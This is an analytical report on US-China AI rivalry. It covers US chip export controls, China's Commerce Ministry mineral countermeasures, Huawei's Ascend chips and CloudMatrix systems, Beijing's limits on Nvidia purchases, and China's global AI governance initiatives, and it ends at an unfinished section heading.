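# Chinese official and scholarly responses to the US AI race framing

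## The US race framing, the chip controls and the Commerce Ministry's countermeasures

The race framing describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win and the other will lose. American fears of losing it date from 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea from there through congressional testimony, defence contracting and company lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation at home would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, asked in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement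 telling Donald Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

Promoters of the framing disagree about what winning would mean. Some Biden administration officials thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, might gain lasting dominance. They concluded that the US should deny China the chips needed to build it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, instead wanted the world to run on American technology. Selling chips would serve that goal, and Nvidia, the leading maker of them, also wants to sell them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, disputes the premise of a race, because he reads Chinese policy as a search for economic and social uses of AI and sees little sign of a state-led race to AGI.

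An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Huawei's Ascend. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the chip and feeds it data at high speed. The US government's official reason for withholding this technology from China is mainly military. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, said that China uses advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses (as reported in Wachtmeister 2025, *China's mineral export restrictions*, Swedish Institute of International Affairs).

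On 7 October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and on 17 October 2023 it tightened both restrictions. According to Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs*, on 2 December 2024 the US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 names to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to receive American technology. The controls of 16 November 2026 dealt with remote access. Chinese firms that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad.

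China has responded by promoting domestic chips, including by limiting purchases of Nvidia chips, and by proposing ways to govern AI worldwide. But the Ministry of Commerce, which runs China's own export controls, has responded fastest.

### Licences and the minerals ban

The ministry's power comes from the Export Control Law of 2020. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) highlights Article 44, which allows enforcement outside China, and Article 48, which permits countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests by abusing export controls.

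The Commerce Ministry began with licensing, announcing on 3 July 2023 that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors and communications equipment, would need a licence from 1 August. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of each. The order named no target country, and a year later the ministry repeated that its controls were not aimed at anyone and that it would approve exports that met the requirements. Licensing gives officials a record of where the metals go, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks they used it to map trade flows before restricting them further.

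According to Chinese customs data, however, exports of both metals to the US and the Netherlands stopped when licensing began and had not resumed by October 2025. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, and Japan had both joined the US controls in March 2023. Japan still received both metals, although much less germanium than before, so joining the controls does not fully explain which countries lost supply. The ministry extended licensing to graphite in October 2023 and to antimony, a metal used in munitions and semiconductors, in August 2024.

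Announcement No. 46, which the ministry issued on 3 December 2024, turned licensing into an open ban. It came one day after the new US chip rules and two days after new regulations strengthened the ministry's powers over third countries. The first clause bans exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to US military users or for military purposes. The second bans, "in principle", exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to any US buyer, and tightens checks on graphite. Trivium China saw the announcement as a clear break from two years of fairly restrained responses.

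Almost no direct trade in gallium and germanium was left for the ban to stop. Unlike the earlier controls, it also tried to stop other countries from re-exporting the goods. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that China could enforce this well in the short run, and thought buyers had probably got round the earlier controls through re-export. The economic stakes are also smaller than the publicity might suggest. Wachtmeister cites a US Geological Survey estimate that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cut US GDP by about $3.1 billion, but he considers the effect on particular military products more serious than the overall loss.

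### What happened to exports and prices

Wachtmeister measured the effects by comparing average monthly exports before each control with the average afterwards, up to October 2025, leaving out the first months of disruption. The price column below shows the highest rise in Europe after the controls, not the average.

| Material | Change in Chinese export volume | Peak price rise in Europe | Destinations with no exports |
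| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium, unwrought | −66% | 365% | US, Netherlands |
| Germanium, wrought | −60% | 400% | US, Netherlands |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | 437% | US |
| Graphite, spherical | −19% | | US (from May 2025) |
| Graphite, artificial | +19% | | |
| Rare-earth magnets | +25% | | |
| Dysprosium oxide | −29% | 289% | US |

The price figures probably overstate the controls' effect. The antimony figure counts from January 2023, about a year and a half before the ministry announced that control, and prices in China and Europe were already rising together before the announcement. Much of the germanium rise came a year after licensing began, when Chinese prices were also higher. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence of the controls' effect. The price of gallium in China rose far less than in Europe and later fell, so manufacturers in China pay less for it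 than their foreign competitors.

This advantage may have been part of the aim. Exports of unwrought gallium fell by 66%, while exports of wrought gallium, the more processed form, fell by only 4%. Wachtmeister lists keeping valuable processing at home among the likely motives.

The controls on gallium, germanium and antimony reduced exports more, and for longer, than those on rare-earth magnets, which drew the most attention in 2025. Magnet exports fell 73% in May 2025, the month after licensing began, but had recovered by July and August.

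### Blacklists and Announcement No. 61

The unreliable entity list targets organisations instead of materials. It bars them from trading with China or making new investments there, and bars Chinese organisations from doing business with them or sending them data. On 9 October 2025 the ministry added 14 foreign entities, most of them in defence. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on technology policy, highlights one from outside defence, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see who made them and how. In 2023 TechInsights found a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone. In 2024 it found parts from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and a US investigation followed. The listing may not stop these teardowns, since they require only a device, but it does cut the company off from Chinese partners and their data.

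On the same day the ministry issued Announcement No. 61, its most ambitious control so far. It took as its model the US foreign direct product rule, under which a good made entirely abroad needs an American licence if it is the direct product of certain US technology, or comes from a plant that depends on such technology. A companion US rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. No. 61 does the same for a list of rare-earth materials, magnets and related products. A seller outside China needs the ministry's licence to ship a listed item to another country in any of three cases:

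- The item contains controlled Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of its value.
- Its maker used Chinese technology for mining, separating, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets.
- The item itself originally came from China.

The threshold is so low that a magnet maker in Japan selling a listed magnet for $1,000 would need Beijing's permission if the magnet contained $1 worth of controlled Chinese material.

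The ministry would normally refuse applications for foreign military users and for companies on its control or watch lists, including subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would review case by case any use in logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military applications. Geopolitechs notes that these limits are almost identical to those in the US controls on China. The ministry's controls matter to chipmakers because yttrium compounds line the chambers of plasma-etching machines, and magnets containing dysprosium keep working in hot equipment.

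No. 61 is not in force. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan on 30 October 2025, and in November China paused the October package for a year. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause began before the first two triggers were due to start on 1 December 2025, so the part of the rule that most resembles the American one has never formally operated. China may have applied something like it informally. South Korean media reported letters from Beijing in spring 2025 telling manufacturers not to supply equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors.

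The pause does not cover the licences that exporters have needed since April 2025 for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

### Chips or tariffs?

Wachtmeister divides the controls into two waves. He thinks those of 2023 and 2024 were mainly a response to US technology restrictions, while those of 2025 were mainly part of the wider tariff war. He bases this largely on their timing.

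| US step | Chinese step | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Gallium and germanium licences, 3 July 2023 | Nine months |
| Tighter chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Graphite licences, 20 October 2023 | Three days |
| No chip round close by | Antimony licences, 15 August 2024 | |
| HBM and equipment controls, 2 December 2024 | Announcement No. 46, 3 December 2024 | One day |
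| 10% tariff, 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals, 4 February 2025 | Same day |
| "Reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | Two days |
| Entity List extended to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | Rare-earth package with No. 61, 9 October 2025 | Ten days |

The first half of the finding holds up reasonably well. No. 46 is the clearest case. The gallium and germanium controls fit less closely, although they came only a few months after the Netherlands and Japan joined the American controls. The graphite controls are harder to interpret because graphite goes mostly into batteries, and Wachtmeister himself suggests the ministry may also have meant them as a warning to the European Union over its inquiry into Chinese electric cars.

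The second half is right about February and April 2025 but, on this evidence, wrong about October. The last US step before No. 61 was an export control, not a tariff. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, and the ministry condemned the rule about an hour after its release. The ten-day gap before No. 61 included a national holiday, and 9 October was the first working day after it. The content of the package also suggests a response to export controls, since it singled out advanced chips and AI for special review, copied the American ownership test and blacklisted a chip analyst. Other US measures of those weeks, such as port fees on Chinese ships, surely contributed too, but October 2025 still looks more like December 2024 than like April 2025.

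Technology restrictions had already complicated the tariff talks that May. After the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs, the US Commerce Department issued guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips. Press accounts, which Geopolitechs describes as unverified, blame this guidance for the escalation that followed. Late that month Washington also banned exports of chip-design software to China. On 27 June the two sides agreed to speed up rare-earth licences, and on 3 July the US lifted the software ban. China appears to have used rare earths to obtain relief from a technology control as well as from tariffs.

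### Suspension, and the test of November 2026

A suspended control is still useful to the ministry because the ministry can reinstate it without new legislation. The ministry first suspended the second clause of No. 46 in November 2025. This made exports to the US possible again, but only under ordinary licensing, according to WorldECR's *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban* (2025). The suspension does not determine how many licences officials grant. In September 2026, when the two governments agreed to extend their truce by two months, US officials were complaining that rare-earth deliveries fell short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

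The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 strained this arrangement. Before the rule, Chinese companies could legally rent top Nvidia chips by the hour in Thailand, Malaysia and other countries (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence before they supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China (CNA, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, 2026). They have 90 days to obtain one, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China.

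The Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November. It asked for talks and said that China would take countermeasures should the US "insist on going its own way", in Global Times' translation (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It did not specify the countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later but reached no new agreement on technology.

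On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The first clause of No. 46, which bans exports to US military users, stayed in force. Zhou Mi, of a research academy linked to the ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

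The ministry could have retaliated by doing nothing, because without a new order the minerals ban would have returned on 28 November, twelve days after the US rule. The extension may not have been a deliberate response to the rule, since its two-month length matches what the governments had agreed in September. Even so, Beijing did not abandon the bargain over a major new chip control, whereas in December 2024 it had responded to one with a ban within a day.

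The truce has not stopped all retaliation. On 22 June 2026, less than two weeks after the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its list of alleged military-linked firms, the ministry barred sales of dual-use goods to ten US companies. On 5 August it tightened controls on drone exports to the US and blacklisted six American entities, measures it called "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). Both times it chose narrow targets and kept the minerals ban suspended.

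By early December, nearly three weeks after the remote-access rule, there was no public sign of a countermeasure against it. The ministry could still respond by letting either mineral suspension lapse. Both run out in January, before the data centres' 90 days end in mid-February and the rule takes full effect.

### The stock charges and the reply to them

Chinese statements about US controls repeat the same few charges. They accuse Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls, disrupting supply chains and breaking the understandings between the two presidents. They also accuse it of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that it applies American law to conduct in other countries. The Foreign Ministry added "typical economic coercion" in November 2026, as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Most of this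 wording had appeared a year earlier, in the Commerce Ministry's replies to the subsidiary rule and to Trump's tariff threats, so it does little to indicate how strongly Beijing will react. The jurisdiction charge does describe the remote-access rule accurately, since the rule restricts which customers a data centre in Malaysia may serve.

China's own controls are open to the same charge. No. 61 would restrict where a Japanese company may sell its magnets, and the June 2026 measure forbids people in any country from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the ten listed firms. The stated grounds also match, because the ministry justified its controls on gallium, graphite and rare earths as necessary to safeguard national security and interests.

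In October 2025 the ministry defended its controls, saying in China Daily's *China defends rare earth export controls, urges US to manage differences* (2025) that they "are not export bans". It said it would license eligible applications, was meeting its non-proliferation duties and had notified other governments beforehand. The distinction between controls and bans is weak, because the US system also works largely through licences, No. 46 was a ban in all but a narrow sense, and gallium exports to the US had stopped while official policy still allowed them under licence.

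A better argument for China is that Washington moved first and that Article 48 allows a reply in kind. In 2023 the ministry presented its mineral controls as directed at nobody, but by 2026 it was making this argument openly, describing the June listings as a response to the Pentagon's list. Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said in China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) that such replies would form a "deterrence mechanism", making Washington hesitate before imposing more sanctions.

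## Huawei Ascend and the push for domestic AI chips

China wanted its own AI chips well before Washington restricted its access to foreign ones. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed high-end chips among the fields where China was far behind. The plan aimed for China to have AI "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, achieve "world-leading" results in some areas by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

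Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China must "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts", and urged self-reliance in AI, including in high-end chips and basic software. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors. In testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) describes these measures as a way to break through American export controls.

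Chan thinks two sets of American decisions made China's old ambition to produce its own chips urgent. The first Trump administration stopped Taiwan's TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 followed. Since then Huawei and its suppliers have tried to make enough usable chips, while officials have pressed Chinese companies to buy them.

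### From design to finished chip

Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML sells and that China cannot buy. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines than one exposure allows. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so fewer chips on each wafer work and each working chip costs more.

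Chan considers this the main bottleneck for now. SMIC, its smaller rival Hua Hong and a network of Huawei-linked plants aim to raise output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, according to a Nikkei report he cites. SMIC is also testing a Chinese-made DUV machine. A Shenzhen laboratory has built an EUV prototype, but commercial use is probably years away.

US controls have also cut Huawei off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei has responded by designing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it uses for the first time in the Ascend 950 series. It has disclosed little about production.

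Packaging then joins the processor to its memory. It also lets Huawei partly work around SMIC's limits by putting two processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package, as it did with the Ascend 910C.

Past Ascend sales are a poor guide to what this domestic supply chain can make. TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in the Ascend 910B, and TSMC dies along with Samsung and SK Hynix memory in samples of the later 910C, so some of those chips relied little on SMIC or Chinese memory. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said again in a September 2025 speech that mainland China would lag in production technology "for a relatively long time" (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). Huawei's strategy is therefore to link large numbers of weaker chips.

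### Replacing CUDA

A competitive chip also needs software. Most AI developers write in general tools such as PyTorch, and Nvidia's CUDA turns their programs into efficient instructions for its processors. Developers have years of code and habits built around CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025 brought Huawei many new users and complaints, the company promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of that year. Huawei (2026) announced that it had done so, and that CANN supports PyTorch and two other widely used tools, Triton and vLLM.

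Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware also adds a style of parallel processing that Nvidia's chips already use, and Chan expects the chip's closer compatibility with CUDA to make switching from Nvidia easier.

The number of developers is still small. David Wang, Huawei's current rotating chairman, put it at 5,270 active each month, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has millions of developers by its own count, which covers registered rather than active ones, but that difference cannot explain a gap this large.

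DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, but rely more on domestic chips for inference, which is running the trained models. Training is harder to move to domestic chips because thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks, and one fault or slow connection can hold up all of them. A trained model can run on far fewer chips.

### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

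Huawei launched a system of 384 linked Ascend 910C chips in March 2025, and its cloud version is called CloudMatrix 384. The natural comparison is with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell processors. The table gives computing power in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of calculations per second, at 16-bit precision. The power figures are estimates that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in April 2025.

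| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Compute per processor | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.31 times |
| Total compute | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 times |
| Power | about 559 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 times |
| Power per PFLOPS | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.3 times |

Huawei's system has more total compute because it has more than five times as many processors, though each is about a third as powerful. It uses more than twice the electricity for the same work. China can probably supply the extra power, since by Chan's figures it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

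The number of chips required is the more serious problem. Matching one Nvidia rack takes about 230 Ascend 910Cs, and China lacks advanced manufacturing capacity. Linking chips makes up for the weakness of each one but increases demand on SMIC.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, also compensates for weaker chips by using more of them, but on a larger scale. It links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Xu said it would have about 57 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 but only 6.7 times the computing power, which means each Ascend would deliver about 12% as much as each Nvidia processor. Both companies' numbers are design figures, which are a limited guide to how well a system performs on a real training run.

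### The roadmap and what Huawei can produce

Xu's September 2025 speech set out three generations of Ascend chips, each with twice the computing power of the one before. A year later Wang moved part of the schedule forward. The compute column gives performance in FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI work.

| Chip | Date given in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Compute in FP8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
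| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | In the current range | 1 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | In the current range | 1 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Due first quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Due third quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Due 2028 | 4 PFLOPS |

The PR chips suit recommendation systems and the first stage of inference, when a model processes a prompt. The DT chips have faster memory, which suits them to training and to generating the answer. This means Huawei has brought forward the version Chinese labs need most, and apparently improved it. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second. The original plan implied 8 terabytes a second.

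Even so, the planned Ascend 970 would fall short of the Blackwell processors in the GB200 NVL72, which deliver about 5 PFLOPS each in FP8 and were already on the market in 2025.

Huawei has been better at keeping its chip designs on schedule than at meeting demand. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company admitted this when it announced new dates for its Ascend chips. It had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

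Published figures for 2026 output are plans, and they count different things. Chan gives 750,000 units for the Ascend 950PR. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 of the older 910C in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 such chips. A range of 600,000 to 800,000 is a fair summary of the plans, but it is quite uncertain how many chips SMIC and the memory suppliers will deliver. Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival in these plans, hoped to add 500,000 of its own.

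Huawei's sales of complete systems have grown. Xu reported more than 300 of the 384-chip systems at over 20 customers in September 2025, and a year later Wang reported more than 1,000 linked systems at over 370 customers. Wang did not give their sizes, so the second figure may include many smaller machines.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Chinese officials first put serious pressure on buyers over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy US export rules. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it again in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The dispute has since shifted to the more powerful H200.

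In November 2025 Reuters reported a stricter rule for data centres that receive state funds. New projects had to use domestic chips. Projects already under way but less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The government did not publish this guidance, so it is hard to tell how strictly officials have enforced it. The guidance did not cover privately funded data centres, where the large internet companies do much of their AI work.

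Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia's H200 chips to be sold to approved Chinese customers, and the US later cleared ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then held the chips back. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under individual Chinese import licences. Washington had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

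By early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. This division makes sense for Beijing because it lets in Nvidia chips for training, where domestic chips are weakest, and keeps inference, the larger and easier market, for Huawei.

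On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October. That seems too low for the Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips, since it comes to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters, or buyers had not yet paid for much of the stock, or the stockpile figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

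If the figure is right, Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power. An H200 delivers about 2 PFLOPS in FP8, so the stockpile would have roughly 1.6 times the computing power of all the Ascend 950PRs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

Buyers have looked for other ways to get Nvidia hardware. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US rules. Buyers would not be doing this if they had an adequate domestic alternative. Huawei cannot fill its own orders, so the import limits probably leave some demand unmet rather than moving all of it from Nvidia to Huawei.

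### The effect of the controls on Chinese labs

One common view is that the controls backfired because they sped up China's chip industry and pushed its labs towards efficient, open models. Another is that a shortage of computing power still holds those labs back. Chan accepts a version of both, and thinks the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

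Market share seems to favour the first reading, but it reflects what companies could get more than what they preferred, because both governments spent much of 2025 keeping Nvidia's products away from Chinese buyers. Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023. Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% in 2025, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites.

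The case on efficiency is stronger. Chinese labs rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text, and on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. DeepSeek has developed a less compute-intensive form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to one another. American labs work on efficiency too, but Chan thinks it is more central for Chinese labs, largely out of necessity.

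In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between US export controls and open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. They counted forks, the copies developers make of a software project to change it, for projects related to large language models. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. The gap was widest around the export controls. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards model compression and cheaper ways of running models.

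The association is modest, since 0.143 forks a week is one extra fork per project every seven weeks. It also doesn't show that the controls caused the increase, because Chinese open models were growing quickly in these years for other reasons. Jin and colleagues note that both governments had promoted open-source AI before the chip controls tightened. The controls probably strengthened China's turn to open models but are unlikely to have started it.

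DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are the best-known example of Chinese efficiency, but they are a poor example of self-reliance because they ran on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China to comply with earlier US limits.

Some of the progress also came from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes the growing use of distillation in China as a way to undercut the chip controls. Chan doubts that distillation explains everything, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese labs have published innovations of their own. Still, clever engineering does not fully explain the good results of Chinese labs with few chips.

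In November 2026 both supports came under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, and the new US rule on remote access threatened Chinese labs' access to the Nvidia chips they rent abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two as a clampdown on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

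Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that month. One source attributed the delay partly to the safeguards against distillation. The remote-access rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain the original delay, but the source said the rule could push the release into 2027. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

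Moonshot's estimate is a worst-case forecast, and the company has reason to stress the damage, but the estimate is consistent with what the labs have been paying for and where they train. The second reading fits training better so far, because losing rented Nvidia chips would not double Moonshot's release cycle if Ascend chips could replace them at short notice. The first reading fits inference better, since DeepSeek is committing to Huawei on a large scale there, and it may fit training better too once the 960DT is available in quantity.

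US controls, Chinese companies' smaller budgets and Beijing's own import policy all contribute to the shortage. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. The H200s in Hong Kong had American permission but were waiting for Chinese approval.

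## China's proposals for governing AI worldwide

China has also responded to the chip controls by proposing how all countries should govern AI. Since 2023 its leaders have argued that every country has a right to advanced AI and that no government should block another's access to it. They have also called for safety testing and human control, which Western governments want too. China set out these proposals in a statement of principles in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, and they led to an international organisation in 2026.

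### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size, strength or "social system". Under this principle, a country's political system is no reason to deny it the technology, whereas Washington justifies its controls partly by what the Chinese state does with computing power.

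In the same paragraph, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. China names no country, but the description fits the US chip controls and the decision of the Netherlands and Japan to join them. It also fits China's own ban on selling gallium to the US, which came 14 months later.

On safety, China asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposes testing systems according to their risk. In *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, an essay from that autumn, Huang found this approach close to what the US, Britain and the EU were then proposing.

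China has given cautious support to a UN institution for governing AI. It backs "discussions within the United Nations framework" on creating one, but does not describe the institution or promise to accept its decisions. The UN suits China because developing countries have far more weight there than in rich-country groups such as the G7.

The US tightened its chip controls on 17 October, one day before Xi's announcement, but the new rules probably did not prompt the Initiative, since much of its wording is older. Huang points to a Foreign Ministry paper of November 2022 that condemned "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development, and to a July 2023 speech at the UN Security Council in which China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs". Governments also plan summits well ahead, and many of the guests at this one came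 from developing countries China wanted to win over. Britain's AI Safety Summit, two weeks later, gave China another reason to speak in October. The first chip controls, of October 2022, probably did influence the Initiative's content, since the Foreign Ministry's complaint about obstruction came a month after them.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

China published a longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern practical cooperation. China calls for faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres, with help for developing countries, which it calls the Global South. It also wants cross-border open-source communities, and systems for testing AI and sharing information about safety threats. Under capacity building, it suggests joint laboratories,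 training programmes and arrangements for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments.

The plan is also more specific about the UN, which China calls the "main channel". China backs two bodies that the UN was already setting up, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, rather than discussions about a future institution. The panel has 40 experts, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Yao, 2026).

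The Action Plan omits the attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures. The nearest equivalent is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". China limits its appeal for openness to "non-sensitive technology resources", and Washington could use that qualification to defend withholding its best chips. The plan contains no budget or deadlines of its own.

Three days earlier, the White House had published America's AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The two governments share some goals, including more data centres and more open models. They differ most in how they approach other countries. The US plans to sell American chips, models and applications to allies as a package, enforce chip controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China directs its proposals at developing countries and wants the UN to coordinate the rules. The Chinese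 plan was hardly a response to the American one, because three days was too short to draft 13 points for a scheduled conference.

China's plan also has a commercial side, even though China presents AI as an "international public good". Yao cites Malaysia, where the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Countries that build on Chinese technology may become long-term customers, much as Washington hopes its allies will for American technology.

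### WAICO

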